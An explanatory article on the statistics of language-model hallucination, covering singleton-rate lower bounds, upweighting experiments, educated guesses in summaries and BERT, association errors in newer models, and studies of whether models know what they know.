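The model may also give valid texts probabilities below the threshold. Suppose these texts make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. Apart from the gap δ, the model must then give 30% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. In both cases, the model writes errors at about twice the rate at which it mislabels test items.

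The formula's minimum can nearly equal the true error rate, as in the case of one person's birthday. A model that knows nothing about the person gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The minimum is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, and the true error rate of a random guess is 364/365, or 0.99726.

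A model might fail to recognize valid text for reasons other than missing facts, and the formula covers those too. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model's input is "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half of the time, however much text it is trained on.

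"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains letter-counting errors in a similar way. Asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found one. The two presumably had similar training data, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves. Decryption is a third case, because no efficient model can recognize the right decryption of a securely encrypted message without the key. A calibrated model that answers such questions will therefore nearly always be wrong.

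### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The minimum depends on δ being close to zero, which Kalai and colleagues derive from the training loss. Suppose that the texts above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution, but the model gives them 70% of its probability. Scaling all of their probabilities down by one factor, and those of the other texts up by another, would correct the total to 60%. This would lower the average loss per text by 0.023, even though the model would have learned nothing about any particular text.

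Let s be a factor that multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold before the total is brought back to 1, and let L be the loss. Then

δ = |dL/ds| at s = 1

The right-hand side is the slope of the loss with respect to s. If the slope is not zero, some adjustment to s would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Pretraining therefore makes δ small, as long as the model is flexible enough to approximate such an adjustment. Researchers can also check whether δ is small by comparing how often training texts and the model's own texts exceed the threshold.

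A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero and is useless. Later training may increase δ, since reinforcement learning optimizes a different score. A later section covers GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning.

### The minimum for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of every other question. Each of the N training examples pairs a question with either its right answer or "I don't know". They treat "I don't know" as a valid response to any question. With probability at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

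err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and "min" selects the question with the fewest wrong answers. The third term accounts for random variation in which examples the training data include.

Training cannot use an answer that the data do not contain, so the proof can treat the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. On those questions, the model's labels in the Is-It-Valid test are right half the time on average, whatever it learned. So err_iiv is at least about half the unseen share, and doubling that bound gives the unseen share, which the singleton rate estimates.

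With a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates for each person and a δ of zero, the second term is 0.005. The result then depends on N:

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.708 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

A negative minimum doesn't constrain the error rate, which can't be below zero anyway. With these values, the theorem gives a positive minimum only above about 330,000 examples. The threshold is this high because the constants in the proof are loose, and a model trained on 10,000 examples would still have to guess the birthdays it hadn't seen.

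Kalai and colleagues prove an upper limit as well. A calibrated model that memorizes the birthdays it has seen and otherwise guesses or abstains at the same rates as the training data has an error rate of at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

For 100 million examples, this is 0.201. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between about 18% and 20%, close to the singleton rate.

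These percentages apply when people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text. Many of the questions are then about famous people, and large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. A test that asked about every person once would include a much larger share of obscure people and would presumably produce a higher error rate.

### Books and articles

In this theory, the minimum error rate depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala conclude that the theory gives no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent references, although invented books, articles and legal cases are among the best-known errors of chat assistants. (A US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting some of these cases.) Most real publications appear many times on the web. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' pages and in several indexes.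 Few references should therefore be singletons, except for those from the last day or so.

Models still invent references. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university, and none of the titles was correct. These errors don't refute the prediction, which rules out only one cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store every title along with the rest of their training text. If so, developers might be able to fix references by changing pretraining or by having the model consult a database, even one built only from the training text. Neither change would help with a fact missing from that text, such as what someone ate for lunch.

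### How well the premises hold

Real training text contains errors. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text because they want a minimum that holds even under ideal conditions, and they expect errors in the text to raise the error rate further. This seems reasonable, since base models do repeat common misconceptions, but they don't prove it. Some other departures from ideal conditions could lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala allow that documents containing several facts might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their minimum would not apply.

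The 2025 theorem also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way. This holds for a question that asks for a birthday in a fixed day-and-month format. In real text, a birthday can appear in phrases such as "was born on", "turned 40" or "shares a birthday with", and a model may fail to connect them. Kalai and colleagues again expect more errors when the phrasing varies. Kalai and Vempala avoid the assumption by defining calibration over facts, but calibration is then impractical to measure for many real models because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible phrasing.

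Copying causes a more serious problem, because both papers assume independent documents. If another website copied every page in the corpus once, no fact would appear exactly once, and the singleton rate would fall to zero. But the copies would add no new facts, so the share of facts missing from the corpus would stay the same. A singleton rate measured on a corpus full of copies would therefore underestimate the minimum error rate. Developers remove many duplicates before training, which makes the assumption more realistic.

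The premise that unseen answers are equally likely to be true fits birthdays fairly well, since births are spread over the whole year. It fits lunches less well because some people eat the same thing every day, and a model that learns their habits can guess better than chance. Kalai and Vempala account for moderate departures from this premise with a factor r, the probability of the most likely unseen statement divided by the average probability of unseen statements. This factor multiplies the third term of their formula, so the minimum error rate falls as the facts become more predictable.

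The arbitrary-facts theorem does not apply to the price of The Lantern, the restaurant from the earlier examples. Prices are not equally likely, and there are only two wrong ones, so the second term is 2/2, which leaves no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues have another theorem for questions with few possible answers, but it applies only when the model cannot abstain. A restaurant description can always leave out the price, so the calculations in the previous section are more informative than either theorem.

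Finally, the theorem assumes that users ask the kinds of questions that the training text answers, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and again expect more errors where it fails.

### Whether errors are inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes a claim only about calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala state explicitly that it does not cover all language models, though the title is easy to read that way. Some models avoid errors by not being calibrated.

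Suppose 5% of the training examples have "I don't know" as the answer and a model outputs it every time. The model gives abstentions a probability of 1, compared with 0.05 in the training data, so δ is 0.95 and the minimum is far below zero.

A more useful model answers correctly whenever it has seen the birthday and abstains otherwise. If the training data contain no abstentions and 20% of future questions concern people the model has not seen, the model puts 20% of its probability on responses absent from the training distribution. Then δ is 0.2, which cancels a singleton rate of 0.2, and the model makes no errors. Most users would prefer this model to a calibrated one, but pretraining would penalize it heavily because the training text contains an answer wherever the model abstains.

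The model from the previous section that only recites an error-free corpus also avoids the minimum error rate because its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can do little of what a language model does.

Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Even a base model could in principle make no errors if it matched the distribution of true text exactly, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data. In OpenAI's post about the paper, they explain that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Vempala went further in a December 2025 talk on the work, saying that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucinations to zero.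 It has not done so partly because of how developers grade their models, which a later section covers.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue for a much broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the output of a correct function, and prove that no computable model can match every computable function. Any model used as a general problem solver must therefore hallucinate on some inputs. Their result also covers fine-tuned assistants and does not depend on calibration.

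Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. If the correct output is a birthday, Xu and colleagues would presumably count "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from that output, while Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Both results can be true, because Xu and colleagues ask whether a model can always give the correct answer, and Kalai and colleagues ask whether it can avoid giving a false one. The second question matters more to someone worried about invented details. The broader theorem also gives no error rate, so the errors could be too rare for anyone ever to see.

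A third line of work is about whether a model can write only valid text and still cover everything valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study this in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), as do Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025). As Kalai and colleagues summarize these papers, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones, a failure called mode collapse.

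The breadth requirement, much like calibration in the singleton argument, rules out a model that avoids errors by limiting what it outputs. How much the trade-off matters in practice depends on the task. An assistant that describes The Lantern using only what its record contains leaves out many true sentences about the restaurant, but someone who wants an accurate listing loses nothing. A novelist or a chemist looking for new molecules would lose more from a similar restriction.

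### Experiments with controlled repetition

It is hard to count how often each fact appears in a web-scale corpus, so Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) built small training sets in which they controlled the count. Their first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Every training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from the film database IMDb. They trained a model on 10,000 statements, used it to generate another 10,000, and counted any generated statement that did not match a true entry as a hallucination.

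Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often statements repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%. In the theory, miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, so the two rates need not be equal. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate.

The result fits the theory, but the test does not isolate the effect of repetition. With the number of statements fixed at 10,000, more repetition also means fewer different statements. A bigram model makes many of its errors by mixing statements, for instance when it picks a film that the co-star made without the actor, and it has less to mix when there are fewer different statements. Some of the rise from 0 to 50% may therefore come from the weakness of bigram models, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a separate cause of error.

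Miao and Kearns then kept the monofact rate fixed and deliberately made the models miscalibrated. They chose some of the training statements at random and counted them an extra time, a method they call upweighting. In a training set of 5,000 statements, upweighting 312 (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest where the monofact rate was high. Upweighting every statement had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

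They also fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on more repetitive data learned faster and hallucinated less.

For the smallest T5 model, the researchers used data with a monofact rate of about 28%. Late in training, they began upweighting 5% of the biographies by repeating them ten times, and the hallucination rate in biographies the model wrote freely dropped by roughly 40%. They also tested prompted recall, in which the model had to complete a sentence such as one giving a named person's birthday. Recall errors dipped slightly and then leveled off near where they had been before the change, while in a model trained without upweighting they kept falling. So the claim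 that upweighting preserves accuracy is true only relative to the model's accuracy when upweighting began.

Late upweighting reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Early upweighting reduced it by 8% to 10% in the GPT-2 models and had little effect in the T5 models. Upweighting both early and late didn't reduce it in any of the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference comes from architecture, since T5 is a sequence-to-sequence model and GPT-2 is autoregressive. With only two models of each type, this is a guess, and the theory doesn't explain the difference because it applies to any architecture.

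Upweighting probably works by making the model more likely to write about the facts it has seen most often. Miao and Kearns describe it as moving probability away from uncertain statements, and they warn that a model may become predisposed to bring up the repeated facts. This brings the model closer to reciting its corpus. It reduces errors when the model can choose whom to write about, but the model has no such choice when a user asks for a particular person's birthday.

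## When an unsupported detail turns out to be right

A model that has never seen a person's birthday will almost always guess it wrong. Other missing details are much easier to guess, and models sometimes add them correctly. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave some early examples in *BART*. They fine-tuned the sequence-to-sequence model BART to write one-sentence news summaries and printed five that it wrote for WikiNews articles. The articles were all newer than the pretraining corpus, so the model could not have memorized reports of the events.

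Lewis and colleagues found the summaries generally accurate. They said the model used background knowledge to complete people's names and to infer that the power company PG&E operates in California. They also noted that the article did not support a claim that a study of coral reefs had appeared in the journal *Science*. Comparing the summaries with the printed excerpts reveals two more problems, shown in the last two rows of the table.

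| Summary | Excerpt from the article | Is the summary right? |
|---|---|---|
| "Boris Johnson" | "Prime Minister Johnson" | Yes |
| "Kenyan runner Eliud Kipchoge" | "Kipchoge" | Yes |
| Customers "in California" | PG&E, high winds and dry conditions, but no state | Yes |
| A study "in the journal Science" | No journal | Apparently not |
| "millions of customers" | "Nearly 800 thousand customers" | No |
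| "US diplomat Anne Sacoolas" | "a diplomat's wife" | No |

The last two are intrinsic errors because they contradict the article. Lewis and colleagues don't mention either one. The excerpts are abridged, so some details that look like additions may have been in the full articles.

The excerpt doesn't support the claim about *Science*, but checking whether the claim is true requires finding the study. It appears to be *Variable effects of local management on coral defenses* (Beatty, Valayil and colleagues, 2019), which tested three corals against the bacterium named in the article. Georgia Tech's *Warming Impedes a Coral Defense, but Hungry Fish Enhance It* (2019) links the same work to Fijian reefs, where the article is set. The study came out in *Science Advances*, a sister journal of *Science*, so the model's guess was close but wrong.

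### What makes a guess educated

An educated guess is an invented detail that the model chose using a pattern that connects it to the input. *Science* was probably an educated guess, since news reports about research often name that journal. The model probably recalled "Boris", because the pretraining corpus must have contained Boris Johnson's name many times. It may also have recalled that PG&E operates in California, or it may have guessed "California" because news about wildfires often mentions the state.

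The chance that an educated guess is right depends on how far the input narrows down the answer. Systematic facts are at one end of this scale and arbitrary facts at the other, and most details fall somewhere between:

- A company's region is often easy to guess, because the company's name or the events in the story give it away.
- A person's name is a good clue to their native language, but it misleads for people whose families have moved or whose parents chose a foreign name.
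- The price range of The Lantern, the restaurant from the earlier examples, is harder. In those examples, the best guess was right half of the time.
- A birthday is close to the arbitrary end, where the best guess is right about once in 365 tries.

A detail's place on this scale also depends on how precise the answer has to be. A region is easier to guess than a city, and "cheap" is easier to guess than an exact price such as £10.50.

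### True additions in news summaries

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) measured how often the details BART adds to a summary are true. Annotators checked 2,838 named entities, such as people, places and dates, in 800 summaries of BBC articles. The articles supported 1,921 of the entities, and another 55 misused something from the article. Of the 862 unsupported entities, 441 (51%) were true and 421 were false. The true share may be slightly higher, because the annotators counted an entity as false if they found no evidence online either way.

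One true addition placed Marl Park in Cardiff. The article also mentioned RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity, so Cardiff would have been a good guess even for a model that had never seen the park's name. A false addition placed a siege in Sydney at "the Waverley cafe". It actually took place at the Lindt café, but the name is plausible because Waverley is a real part of Sydney.

To separate true additions from false ones, the researchers computed two probabilities for each entity. The prior is the probability of the entity, such as "Cardiff", given only the rest of the summary, and the posterior is its probability given the article as well. If the article does not make an entity more likely, the article probably contains no clue to that entity, and the entity is more likely to be wrong. The average posterior was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13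 for false ones.

A simple classifier labeled each entity based on the 20 most similar annotated entities, using the two probabilities and whether the entity appeared in the article. It correctly classified 91% of entities as true or false. A rule that rejected every entity absent from the article was correct for 81%, while accepting every entity would have been correct for about 85%, the share that were true. When the classifier had to sort entities into supported details, true additions and false additions, it found only 56% of the false additions.

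BART had seen many of the true details during fine-tuning, in other stories on the same subject. Adding them is closer to recall than to guessing, so the 51% should not be read as its success rate at guessing. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained a second model on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and it gave a low probability to many of the true details BART had added. They took the entities on which the two models differed most and searched both collections for the ten most similar articles. Each entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the BBC articles and 0.77 times in the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

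Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add true details that aren't in its source. Maynez and colleagues accept such details if they improve the summary, and Cao, Dong and Cheung argue that a detail such as Jean-Claude Juncker's title gives readers useful background. But a reader who has only the summary can't tell a true addition from a false one.

### Guessing from a name

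Google's BERT, a model that learned to fill in blanked-out words, shows how an educated guess can pass for knowledge. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists the answers BERT gave when asked for the native language of five French-speaking actors: French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane. Most of these answers suit the names, but only the one for Marais is correct, and BERT may have guessed that one from the name too.

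The questions came from LAMA, a benchmark of facts written as sentences with a missing word. Poerner and colleagues removed questions a name could give away. They first deleted those whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. For questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they asked BERT which language, country or city each part of the person's name was common in. If the right answer was among BERT's top three answers for either the first or the last name, they deleted the question.

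BERT's average accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The table gives the results for five kinds of question.

| Question | Correct on all questions | Correct after the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of a product | 85.6% | 31.4% |
| Native language | 72.2% | 45.8% |
| Location of a headquarters | 32.4% | 23.1% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 9.8% |
| Date of birth | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The order roughly matches the scale from systematic to arbitrary. A person's name gives no clue to their date of birth, so the deletions removed no date-of-birth questions, and BERT got nearly all of them wrong. The published figures imply that BERT had answered about 92% of the deleted native-language questions correctly.

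The drop in accuracy was probably not mainly due to the remaining questions being harder. In a control experiment, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name in the input with a numerical representation of the person or thing, computed from Wikipedia's text and links. Accuracy on questions about native languages then fell only from 85.8% to 81.9% after the deletions.

The 45.8% is still an imperfect measure of what BERT had memorized. The deleted questions may include facts it knew, and the remaining ones include every question in which the name suggests the wrong language, such as the one about Ceccaldi.

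The wording of a question can prompt a guess even when the question names no one. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) blanked out the person as well as the answer, leaving sentences like "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the question types, BERT's predictions still correlated strongly with those it made when given the name. Sometimes the most accurate wording asked for a different fact. "Was born in" led to the right workplace 40% of the time, compared with 11% for "used to work in", presumably because it brought up cities that happened to be common answers in the test.

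Cao, Lin and colleagues therefore built a second test in which every answer to a given type of question was equally common. The five most common answers covered only 8% of its questions on average, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52%. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new test. Some of the drop may be because spreading the answers evenly brings in more obscure places, which are harder to recall.

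### Subjects that the training text seldom mentions

Suppose that a model recalls the answer for a share r of the people it is asked about and guesses for the rest, and that its guesses are right with probability g. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = r + (1 − r) × g

The table compares birthdays with native languages, assuming that a guess from the name is right 60% of the time.

| Share recalled | Accuracy on native languages | Accuracy on birthdays |
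|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 64% | 10% |

Questions about a person's language and birthday look almost equally easy when the person is well known. For obscure people, accuracy on languages stays fairly high because the model can guess when it doesn't recall the answer, but accuracy on birthdays drops sharply. A high score on guessable facts is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorized them.

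How much a model recalls depends on how often its training text mentions the subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents, and the evidence for this link was causal as well as correlational. The researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. Letting a model look up documents while answering reduced its dependence on the pretraining text.

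*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models still do much worse on rarely mentioned facts, according to a review of this research in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026).

These results come from models that are now several generations old. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on questions about scientists with Wikipedia pages. Each question asked which of two scientists fits a description, and fame was measured by the page's views, length and external links. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, was wrong on 5.1% of questions when at least one scientist was in the top 1% by fame, and on 10.9% when neither was. For DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, the rates were 27.8% and 38.4%. Newer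 models still make more mistakes about less famous people, but error rates can differ more between two models from the same period than between more and less famous people.

### When the usual association misleads

Hu and colleagues designed the test to check whether models choose the usual association even when they know facts that rule it out. They paired scientists with very similar careers, and for each pair Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that excluded one. In their example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description is of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Someone who skims it may answer Einstein because so much writing connects him with relativity.

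The test has 2,925 questions. Four model families answered them without web search, each at a low and a high reasoning setting, except DeepSeek, which was tested with reasoning off and on. Given only the two names and the description, the models were wrong on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. When the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst was wrong on 3.4%. The questions were therefore answerable, and most errors occurred because the models failed to use the right fact when the prompt didn't supply it.

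Two extra questions per item tested whether the model knew the relevant facts about each scientist. At its low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly on 76% of items, but it still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. Across all configurations, models had answered both extra questions correctly in 36% to 80% of their errors, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. A model can guess the extra questions correctly, so these results may overstate what the models knew. Gemini had the lowest error rates, perhaps partly because it was used in writing the test.

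More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT-5.2's error rate fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

Hu and colleagues found similar errors in 500 everyday choices where the prompt contained the deciding fact. A typical question of this kind is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Writing about short distances usually recommends walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

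They explain such errors by how often the training text contains each association. In simplified form, their theorem is

P(usual answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (f_usual / f_right) × (c_usual / c_right)

Here f is how often the training text pairs a clue with a way of answering, and c is how confident the model is in the answer if it follows that pairing. If the text pairs short distances with walking 20 times as often as it pairs car washes with bringing the car, and c is the same for both, the model favors walking by about 20 to 1.

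The theorem assumes that nothing else in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two associations. Its conclusion depends largely on that assumption, but whether the model takes account of the rest of the prompt is the question at issue. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may avoid the error if it has learned from its training text how the two clues interact. They also could not measure the frequencies, because the developers have not published the training text.

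Hu and colleagues found that every configuration did better on the 61% of questions in which the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at its high setting was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and on 13.5% of the rest. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, that models just prefer famous names, because such a preference would make them do worse when the wrong scientist is more famous. Models may know enough about a famous scientist to rule that person out. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are narrower, such as those between a scientist and an award or a university, but they have not tested this directly.

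### The ratio of true to false guesses

The minimum error rate from the previous section relies on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that this leaves a model almost no chance of producing a true statement it has not seen. They relax the assumption by separating out the frontier, a group of unseen candidates that the training data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out. Each frontier candidate has a probability between α and β of being true. Almost all other unseen statements are still false.

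Let γ be the average probability of being true among the frontier candidates that the model outputs, counting each as often as the model outputs it. Then a share γ of these outputs should be true and a share 1 − γ false, so

true outputs / false outputs = γ / (1 − γ)

At a γ of 0.8, the model produces four true statements for each false one. At 0.5, it produces equal numbers of each, and at 0.1, one true statement for every nine false ones. The same formula applies to the price of The Lantern. Always guessing "cheap" gives a γ of 0.5, with as many right prices as wrong ones. Sampling gives a γ of 0.38, with about six right prices for every ten wrong ones.

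A model can improve its ratio of true to false statements by being more selective. Suppose it has 100 candidate statements, half with a 0.8 probability of being true and half with a 0.2 probability. If it outputs all of them, it produces 50 true and 50 false statements on average. If it outputs only the more likely half, it produces 40 true and 10 false on average. The ratio rises from 1 to 4, but the model leaves out 10 true statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe this as a choice between incremental and ambitious science.

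Some of a model's new statements will also come from outside the frontier, which makes the overall ratio worse. If this share is ρ, then apart from small correction terms, the expected rate of true new statements lies between

α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − miscalibration)

and

β × (monofact rate + miscalibration)

The monofact rate appears in both limits, so the quantity that sets a minimum on false statements also helps determine how many true new ones to expect. The limits can be far apart. With a monofact rate of 20%, perfect calibration, an α of 0.1, a β of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.2, they are 1.6% and 10%. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so the theory is more useful for predicting whether the rate of true new statements will rise or fall than for predicting its value.

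### New materials and DNA edits

The researchers tested that direction by fine-tuning two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. They call these base models in an appendix, but OpenAI and Google had already trained them to follow instructions. The experiments therefore vary the monofact rate of fine-tuning data and don't show what happens in pretraining.

In the materials task, the prompt lists chemical elements, desired properties and the geometry of a crystal with its elements hidden, and the model must name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. In the DNA task, the model receives a 200-base sequence and must find the single edit that changes its activity in a specified way in three cell types.

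For each task, the researchers built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. In both tasks and both models, a higher rate led to more correct answers. On the materials test, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula within 16 tries for 21.3% of the questions at a rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Most of the gain came between the rates of 50% and 100%.

However, "monofact" means something different here than in the theory. A material counts as a monofact if no other training example combines the same elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide would not count if both were in the data, because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, even though their formulas are separate facts. The experiment therefore shows the effect of rare combinations of elements more directly than the effect of facts that appear once. Having more combinations to learn from does not fully explain the gain, because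 accuracy still rose with the monofact rate when the researchers fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 in 10,000 examples.

They also varied how much the prompt revealed, using the gpt-oss-20b models trained at a monofact rate of 100%. Given only the elements, the model found 13.9% of the formulas within 16 tries, compared with 27.8% given the full prompt. Adding half of the reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, which had seen the answer, raised the figure to 56.4%, and adding all of it raised it to 97.3%. The formulas were equally new to the model each time, but the extra clues moved them from the arbitrary end of the scale toward the systematic end.

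The theory predicts that false new statements will increase along with true ones. Both increased when gpt-oss-20b answered questions about unseen materials from the November 2024 copy, the same source as its training data. On questions whose answers it had seen in training, every additional new formula was false, because the right answer was not new.

On the later materials, the false outputs fell as the correct ones rose. At every monofact rate, 98% to 99% of the model's output was new, so that share could barely grow. A higher rate mainly replaced wrong formulas with right ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the test materials, whose mix of elements differed much more from the training data. Their theorems don't cover such a shift, but anyone looking for new materials would face one. The count of false outputs is probably too high, because a different formula that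 met all the requirements would still count as wrong.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the models for one pass over each training set. When they trained gpt-oss-20b for three or five passes over the second-stage materials data, accuracy was roughly the same at every monofact rate, so a high rate was no longer an advantage. Miscalibration now rose with the monofact rate, which should weaken the trend according to the theory. The extra passes improved accuracy at low monofact rates but reduced it at high ones.

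## Whether a pretrained model can tell recall from guessing

A model can produce the same sentence whether it recalls the price for The Lantern or guesses it, but something inside the model might still differ between the two cases. Researchers have looked for a difference in the model's probabilities, its internal activity and its answers to questions about its own knowledge. They often describe any such difference as the model "knowing what it knows", a phrase that covers four separate properties. A model can have some of these properties without the others.

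| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration over tokens | The probability of each next token matches how often that token comes next | "Cheap" gets 50%, and half of similar descriptions continue with "cheap" |
| Calibration over meanings | The total probability of all wordings of an answer matches how often the answer is right | "Cheap", "inexpensive" and "low-priced" together get 50%, and half of similar restaurants are cheap |
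| Familiarity signal | Internal activity differs between subjects the model can recall facts about and subjects it can't | The name "The Lantern" produces different activity from the name of a famous restaurant |
| Abstention | The model writes that it doesn't know, or leaves the detail out because it doesn't know | "I don't know what meals cost at The Lantern" |

The base model in the earlier price examples is calibrated over tokens but almost never writes that it doesn't know a price. If one in 1,000 training descriptions states that the writer doesn't know the price, a calibrated model will write this at about the same rate, however few of the prices it has learned. Its uncertainty is in the token probabilities, which readers of the finished sentence don't see.

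### Calibrated probabilities

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing the prices it knows from the ones it guesses. Suppose two models each name a price for 100 restaurants. Model A gives every answer a probability of 50% and gets half of them right. Model B has memorized 50 of the prices and gives those answers a probability of 100%. It guesses the other 50, gives each guess a probability of 50%, and gets half of them right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only Model B's probabilities help a user decide which answers to trust.

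AUROC measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Model B has 0.83. Even a perfect AUROC would not show that a model can tell recalled answers from guesses, because a guess can be right. For example, BERT may have been confident in its correct answer that Jean Marais spoke French only because his name looks French.

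In an early study of calibration, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering. They found that the probabilities the models assigned to their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were correct.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had more success at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so it didn't have to split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. A model can therefore be fairly good at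 judging the options it is given and still be bad at recognizing that none of them is right.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models write an answer and then judge whether it was true. The models generally gave "True" a higher probability when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Larger models separated right answers from wrong ones better, but models tended to overrate their own answers. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their answer would be correct. Models trained on trivia could partly predict which math and coding questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those subjects.

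A model could predict whether it will answer correctly just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, the researchers compared two similarly capable models with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the predictions.

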